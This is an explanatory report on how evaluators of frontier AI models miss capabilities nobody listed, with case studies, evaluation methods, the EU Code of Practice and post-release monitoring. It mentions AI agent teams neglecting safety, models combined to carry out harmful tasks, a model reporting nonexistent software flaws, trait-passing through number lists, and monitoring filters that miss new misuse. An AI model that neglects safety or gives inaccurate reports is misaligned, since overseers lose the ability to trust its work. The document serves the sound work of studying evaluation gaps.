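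This problem looks more like a weakness of organisations than a new capability. Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea from research on people, including studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency and of the decisions before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Their best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements, which is also familiar from human workplaces. Thinking about people helped them find and explain the problem, but they had to think about organisations rather than a programmer's job.

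Groups of models can also gain dangerous abilities. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, who showed that someone could combine two models to carry out harmful tasks that neither could do reliably alone. Testing each model separately would have understated the danger of using them together.

Two of Srinivasan's co-authors work at Anthropic, so at least one developer's staff were studying teams of AI agents by 2026. But the teams in their experiments had nine to twelve agents, all Claude models working towards a shared goal. The experiments provide little evidence about thousands of agents from different companies with conflicting instructions, which could do more damage and would be much harder to test.

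### Software flaws as a control case

If evaluators miss abilities because they haven't listed them, they should do better with abilities they have listed. Finding and exploiting software flaws is a good control case because security researchers do it for a living. The AI Security Institute has tracked these skills in AI models since 2023, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because the company considered the model's hacking ability a major advance.

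The tests did show an improvement in exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90 percent interval was wide, from three to thirteen months ahead.

The AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview could solve 73 percent of its expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

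Mythos Preview was not a complete surprise either. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, notes that Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had already made a notable jump in February.

Evaluators had more trouble measuring whether Mythos Preview was better at finding software flaws. Epoch AI found no benchmark for this on which the best models still had room to improve, so it looked at the number of serious flaws that 21 organisations had recorded. That number was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched more. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that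 weren't real.

The control case therefore partly supports the complaint about evaluations. The evaluations registered a jump in an ability that was on the list and could cause severe harm. But the tests for this skill still fell behind the models, even though everyone knew that security researchers look for flaws. Evaluators can fail to measure an ability for reasons other than a lack of imagination.

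### The seeds of the elliptic curves

A discovery by Claude in October 2026 is harder to classify. Websites prove their identity with digital signatures, many of which depend on equations called elliptic curves. In 2000 the United States adopted a set of standard curves, each derived from a long number called a seed. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a secret weakness.

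According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He no longer remembered the exact words. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a prize for recovering the original text, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*. People, including some Anthropic employees, guessed at phrases, but none worked.

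An Anthropic employee then gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*). Claude solved it in under half an hour. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) explains that Claude tested whether the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s. It found that they had, and that whoever ran the program had started it from the computer's clock. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds (Valsorda, 2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*).

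On balance, Claude's search for the seeds was a human search done faster, with a better guess about where to look, rather than a new capability. The question had been open for more than 25 years, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counted as new partly because that problem had also been open for a long time. But many of the world's best mathematicians had worked on it, while few people had searched for the seeds, and most of those had followed a misleading recollection. Claude used standard mathematical tools, and a rich government could probably have bought the answer in 2025 by paying a few cryptographers to test other explanations.

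It isn't clear how much credit Claude deserves for that guess. The employee had left out the story about the joke, so Claude had no misleading clue to ignore. To find out how much the guess depended on the model and how much on the way the question was asked, someone would have to give Claude the full story and give only the bare question to cryptographers who had never heard it.

The discovery did no harm. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had too few seeds to choose from to plant the kind of weakness critics had described. But a model that can reconstruct how someone generated a secret number could be dangerous if the number still protected something. This ability came to light because an employee was curious about an old puzzle, not through an evaluation.

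### Testing for outcomes

Evaluators can account for abilities they haven't listed by testing for a harmful outcome and leaving the method to the model. Phishing, for example, means tricking people into revealing secrets such as passwords. One approach is to research the target and build a convincing fake website. Another is to recognise the target's writing on an anonymous account and use what they say there to gain their trust. If evaluators check only whether the target reveals the secret, they will count a success by any method, including one that no human fraudster has used.

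Critics of current evaluations used this example in 2024 to argue the opposite. They accepted that evaluators could test for the use of anonymous accounts once somebody had suggested it, but doubted that anyone would. An outcome test partly answers this objection, because nobody has to suggest the method. But ethical testers would normally invent the target, and an invented person has no anonymous account or years of old posts. The model could not use the second method, so it might fail a test that it would pass against a real person. The tester could write a history for the invented target, but would first have to realise that the history mattered.

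Graders can also mistakenly describe an outcome by the method they expect. Valsorda's announcement offered the prize for "cracking these five hashes", on the assumption that a hidden sentence existed. He still paid when Claude found a different explanation. An automatic grader that accepted only an English sentence would have marked the correct answer wrong.

Evaluators can also miss a capability because the model doesn't attempt the problem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common encryption method, though neither attack affected systems in use. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' published prompts, in which they complain that models tend to think such a problem is impossible "so they don't try". An evaluator who accepted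 the model's first answer would have recorded a failure.

The next table lists how evaluators could miss each ability even if they had thought of testing for the outcome.

| Ability or behaviour | Named in the twelve thresholds? | How a test could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying an author | No | The assistant refuses, or the target has no real writing to recognise |
| Passing on a trait | No | The test opens with different text from the training data |
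| Neglecting safety in a team | No | The evaluator tests a single agent |
| Exploiting software flaws | Yes | The tasks are too easy to separate the best models |
| Explaining the curve seeds | No | The grader expects a phrase |

The most dangerous ability in the table is also the only one that the thresholds name. This gives defenders of current evaluations some evidence that threat models direct attention to the right places, but the evidence is weak because the five cases are hand-picked and no table can include an ability that nobody has noticed. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the report from a 2025 meeting of more than a hundred people from eleven countries, includes assessing new capabilities among its priorities for AI safety research.

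Outcome tests also can't detect a capability until the model is good enough to succeed, a limit that better design can't fully remove. A model that gives an author's name a 6 percent probability would rarely help a fraudster, so a phishing test would probably record no effect. It would miss the 6 percent figure, which would have been the useful result for forecasting the next model.

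## Methods for finding capabilities that nobody listed

An ordinary evaluation begins with a named capability. Carro and colleagues describe an evaluation's target as including something specific, such as legal reasoning or deception. To find unlisted capabilities, evaluators can instead have a model invent the tasks, spend long hours with a model themselves, work backwards from a harm, or watch what happens after release.

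### One model testing another

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the scientist, invent tasks for another, the subject. Their program repeats this loop:

1. It keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!", and shows the scientist a random sample.
2. The scientist writes a new family of tasks as computer code, with instructions for the subject and a way to mark the answers. It checks its work for errors and adjusts the difficulty.
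3. The program finds the most similar tasks in the archive. The scientist discards the new one unless it is "interestingly new" by comparison.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness, and archives the task.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the filter. Each task cost about ten cents, so the whole run would have cost about $500 even if every round cost that much. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it didn't make the replacement. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end of the run, so the method could have found more.

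People recruited online judged 92 percent of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic marks mostly matched theirs but were slightly too high, and they matched less closely on tasks that people rated very difficult. This is a problem because a capability beyond human reach is likely to show up on those tasks.

At least one of the published successes looks doubtful. The task was to describe a solid object from three views of it. GPT-4o described a pyramid 3 units high, then gave the object's total height as 5 units. Lu and colleagues present this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. The two heights are consistent only if the base is a block 2 units thick, but GPT-4o described the base as a square, which has no thickness.

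A bigger weakness is that the scientist learned what a task is from text that people wrote. Most of its proposals were tasks that people already set one another, such as Sudoku, ciphers, debugging and legal questions. The filter compares each proposal only with the archive, so a task can pass as new even if people can already do it.

The method can still reveal facts that nobody has written down. Lu and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 that Meta released in July 2024, and GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. That data therefore couldn't have included reports of the Llama model's failures, but GPT-4o found a logic puzzle of a familiar kind that sent Llama into an endless loop.

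The choice of scientist, the model that invents the tasks, also matters. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o in 46 groups, compared with 25 groups when GPT-4o tested itself. One of Claude's tasks was to create a language for creatures that communicate by echolocation. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientists, which should widen the search, but the available language models were all trained on much the same human writing.

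*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a later system that shows its model an existing task and asks for one that is "interestingly different". Ward's students had similar instructions when they invented fruit, and about half still relied on fruit they knew.

Lu and colleagues tested only single exchanges of text, so their loop couldn't have found that teams of agents neglect safety. It also couldn't have found that a model can pass on a preference through lists of numbers, because that effect appears only after someone trains a second model. It might have proposed a task such as identifying who wrote a paragraph, but it would have needed real paragraphs by known authors to check the answers.

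### Long, unscripted work with a model

People can also explore a model without a fixed list of tasks, as a field biologist watches animals. In 1960, within months of starting to observe wild chimpanzees at Gombe, Jane Goodall saw one strip the leaves from a twig and use it to fish termites out of a mound. Many scientists then believed that only people made tools. An experimenter could have tested chimpanzees for years without thinking to look for this behaviour. Once Goodall had described it, others could count how often it happened and compare groups.

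People writing with GPT-4's base model discovered in a similar way that it could name the author of a text. They might not have found this ability if they had used the assistant version.

At $100 an hour, one person exploring a model for 20 working days costs $16,000, about thirty times as much as Lu and colleagues' whole run. Goodall had decades to study chimpanzees, but a developer may replace a model within months, and some of what an explorer has learned will not apply to the next one. Explorers also can't notice effects that don't show up in a single conversation, such as a preference hidden in lists of numbers.

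The findings are also hard to trust at first, because people remember the striking conversations. If a coincidence that looks like a hidden ability turns up in 1 percent of conversations, an explorer who has a thousand of them will collect ten good stories. An observation such as "it knew who I was" needs several more steps before it counts as evidence:

1. Save the whole conversation, the exact version of the model and its settings.
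2. Run the same text many times and count the failures as well as the successes.
3. Repeat the test on new material. For author identification, this means text published after the model's training ended, by both famous and obscure writers.
4. Test the dullest explanation. If the model names the author just as often from a paraphrase that keeps the subject but changes the style, it is recognising the subject.
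5. Give the test to somebody who hopes it will fail.

The third and fourth steps turn the exploration into an ordinary evaluation, so exploration is better judged as a source of tests than as a replacement for them.

### Working backwards from a harm

Engineers have long had methods for finding dangers in a system before it hurts anyone. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, review several that might suit AI. One is the fishbone diagram, which has the bad event as the head of a fish and its possible causes as the bones. Applied to a language model, it could go like this:

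1. Choose an outcome. Suppose that an anonymous critic of a government goes to prison.
2. Ask what must have happened just before. Officials learned the critic's name.
3. List the ways they could have learned it, such as an informer, a leaked account record, facts in the critic's posts, or the critic's writing style.
4. For each, ask whether a model could do it or make it much easier, whether or not anybody does it for a living.
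5. Test every ability for which the answer isn't clearly no.

The fourth step leads evaluators to author identification even if nobody has seen a model do it, which is the method's main advantage over a list of jobs. Unlike an outcome test, the method also lets evaluators measure the ability while it is still weak.

Other methods start from the system. In a hazard and operability study, engineers combine each property of a process with words such as "no", "more" and "less". For "more pressure" in a chemical plant, they ask what would burst. For "more information" in a model that writes training data, they might ask whether a list of numbers could carry more information than it appears to, although it is easy to pick the right word in hindsight.

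Ziosi and colleagues warn that engineers developed these methods for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour. One common technique, failure mode and effects analysis, divides a system into parts and asks how each could fail. That works for a pump, but nobody can divide a language model into parts with known jobs. Ziosi and colleagues also cite Koessler and Schuett, who recommended the fishbone diagram for AI but thought it unsuitable for dangers that arise from interactions, such as competition between developers. Koessler and Schuett added that lists of risks can give a false sense of completeness.

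When analysts work backwards from harmful outcomes, the capabilities they find depend heavily on which outcomes they choose, as Meta's 2025 framework shows. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, Meta defined catastrophic outcomes, mapped their causes, and then described scenarios sufficient to bring them about. It considered only risks that it judged plausible, catastrophic, new and irreparable. The most urgent outcomes involved cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which other companies had already listed. An analysis that starts from mass death will not identify capabilities that could be used to imprison a critic.

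### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risks, roughly those that come from the most advanced capabilities and could do widespread damage in the EU.

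The Code always requires developers to consider four such risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

It also requires developers to search for other risks. They must list the risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking into account what they know about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. They then analyse the listed risks and decide which are systemic.

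The Code's examples include risks to privacy and freedom of expression, so a developer who follows it has reason to consider author identification. The published list of capabilities has fourteen entries, one more than Prandi and colleagues counted. The extra entry covers capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", which describes a harm without specifying the ability that would cause it. But a developer could decide that identifying authors isn't a systemic risk, perhaps because cheap models can do it too.

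The Code requires evaluations to include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is close to what critics of fixed task lists want, but the requirement is part of the analysis of each risk that the developer has already identified. A company could satisfy it by letting testers improvise on cyberattacks, without testing what else the model can do. If the testers happened to find something unrelated, it would count as information about the model and should be used in drawing up the next list of risks.

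The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but it doesn't set aside any of that time for open-ended work.

### How developers have applied it

The Future of Life Institute compared the Code with the safety frameworks that five companies had in 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced theirs.

| Company | Treatment of unknown risks in its 2025 framework |
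|---|---|
| Anthropic | No specified method before release; attack testing and rewards for reported flaws may help |
| OpenAI | Attack testing and rewards for reported flaws |
| Google DeepMind | A promise to keep assessing whether other areas carry severe risks |
| Meta | Workshops with experts to identify new outcomes or scenarios, then new tests for them |
| xAI | No specified method; more realistic test settings |

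Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) were harsher in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve developers on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored between 0 and 10 percent on identifying unknown risks. Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Emirati company G42 came closest because they at least mentioned that testing might reveal new or emerging risks.

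Meta's workshops look like the sort of process that Stelling and colleagues say no company has. The disagreement probably comes from their criterion, which is open-ended testing of the model, whereas a workshop only collects risks that experts can imagine. They also scored written promises, so a company that explores its models thoroughly but doesn't mention it would get no credit. Even so, if twelve companies all write at length about weapons and cyberattacks and almost nothing about unknown risks, unknown risks are unlikely to be a priority at most of them.

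These frameworks were written before the Commission could enforce the rules. Enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it follows the Code, covers the same four categories the Code specifies. It describes a broader process for identifying risks, drawing on internal research and outside experts, but that process has so far added no fifth category. It also addresses "foreseeable" risks of severe harm, for example more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and a thousand separate unmaskings of anonymous critics would be hard to count as one incident.

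OpenAI also describes independent laboratories' work on its models as open-ended testing. As with the Code's testing requirement, outside teams choose their own methods but the subject is fixed. Their findings concern "a particular frontier capability".

### Watching models in use

Millions of users will try things that no test team would. The Code therefore requires developers to keep gathering information after release, and suggests collecting feedback, paying for reports of flaws, and reading public forums and social media. Developers must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within ten days if somebody has died.

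OpenAI relies on this kind of observation to detect harmful manipulation, because it thinks monitoring a released model often addresses that risk better than testing beforehand. It looks for incidents through automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, and notices from regulators or the press.

Automated monitoring that searches only for known kinds of misuse has the same problem as a list of tests. A filter for questions about nerve agents will miss a user who pastes in a stranger's blog post and asks who wrote it. A company could instead group conversations by similarity, as Lu and colleagues grouped their tasks, and have staff read the groups that fit no category. Because the conversations are private, the company would need to remove personal details first, which is harder now that models can identify people from what remains.

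Author identification is a documented case of an unlisted ability that users discovered, rather than a monitoring system. Lermen and colleagues' study came two years later, which shows how slow this route can be. OpenAI had given the GPT-4 base model only to selected users, so the case also shows the value of letting outsiders use more than the finished assistant. Under the Code, developers should give enough independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

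Incident reports also depend on somebody noticing the harm and connecting it to a model. A plane crash caused by pilot error leaves physical evidence, but the imprisoned critic may never learn how the police found out. Ziosi and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent events that attracted attention. A developer that has published a model's weights for anyone to download also can't monitor most of the model's use or recall it.

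### False alarms and a fixed share of the effort

A fair objection to open-ended searching is that it has no natural end. Forecasters who imagined freely in the 1960s made some successful predictions but also predicted human hibernation, and a program that invents tasks for ten cents each can produce false alarms much faster. If a specialist needed half a day to check each of the 1,330 tasks from Lu and colleagues' run, the checking would take 665 working days, or about three years. Specialists could otherwise spend that time testing for known dangers such as biological weapons. Tests for known dangers still need work, since Epoch AI could not find a hard enough test for discovering software flaws.

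A company can limit the loss by reserving a small, fixed share of its testing for the search. Ten evaluators working the 20 business days that the Code suggests would have 200 days of work between them. Reserving 5 percent would give the search 10 days and leave 190 for the listed dangers. At half a day each, the evaluators could check only 20 of the 1,330 candidates. They would have to choose those 20 by how much harm the ability could do, and have the program rerun the rest on new examples to rule out chance results. Exploration by people fits even less well into 10 days and would probably have to continue between releases.

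It is hard to say whether 5 percent would be more or less than evaluators spend now, because there seems to be no public figure. The Code requires developers to tell the AI Office what resources their evaluation teams had, but not what share went to open-ended work, and companies only have to publish a summary. The closest evidence is about what companies have promised. In an earlier scorecard, Future of Life Institute (2025) gave all five leading companies it rated a zero for commitment to an adequate method of open-ended testing, including the time, resources and model access it would need.

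The argument for a reserved share would be stronger if anyone had measured what such a search finds. A developer could do this by keeping a dated record of every unlisted ability its search found before release. A year later, somebody who hadn't seen the record would list the unlisted abilities that users and outside researchers had reported since then. If that list had eight abilities and the record contained two of them, the search would have found a quarter of what others noticed. The developer could then weigh that result against the 10 days spent searching and raise or lower the share.
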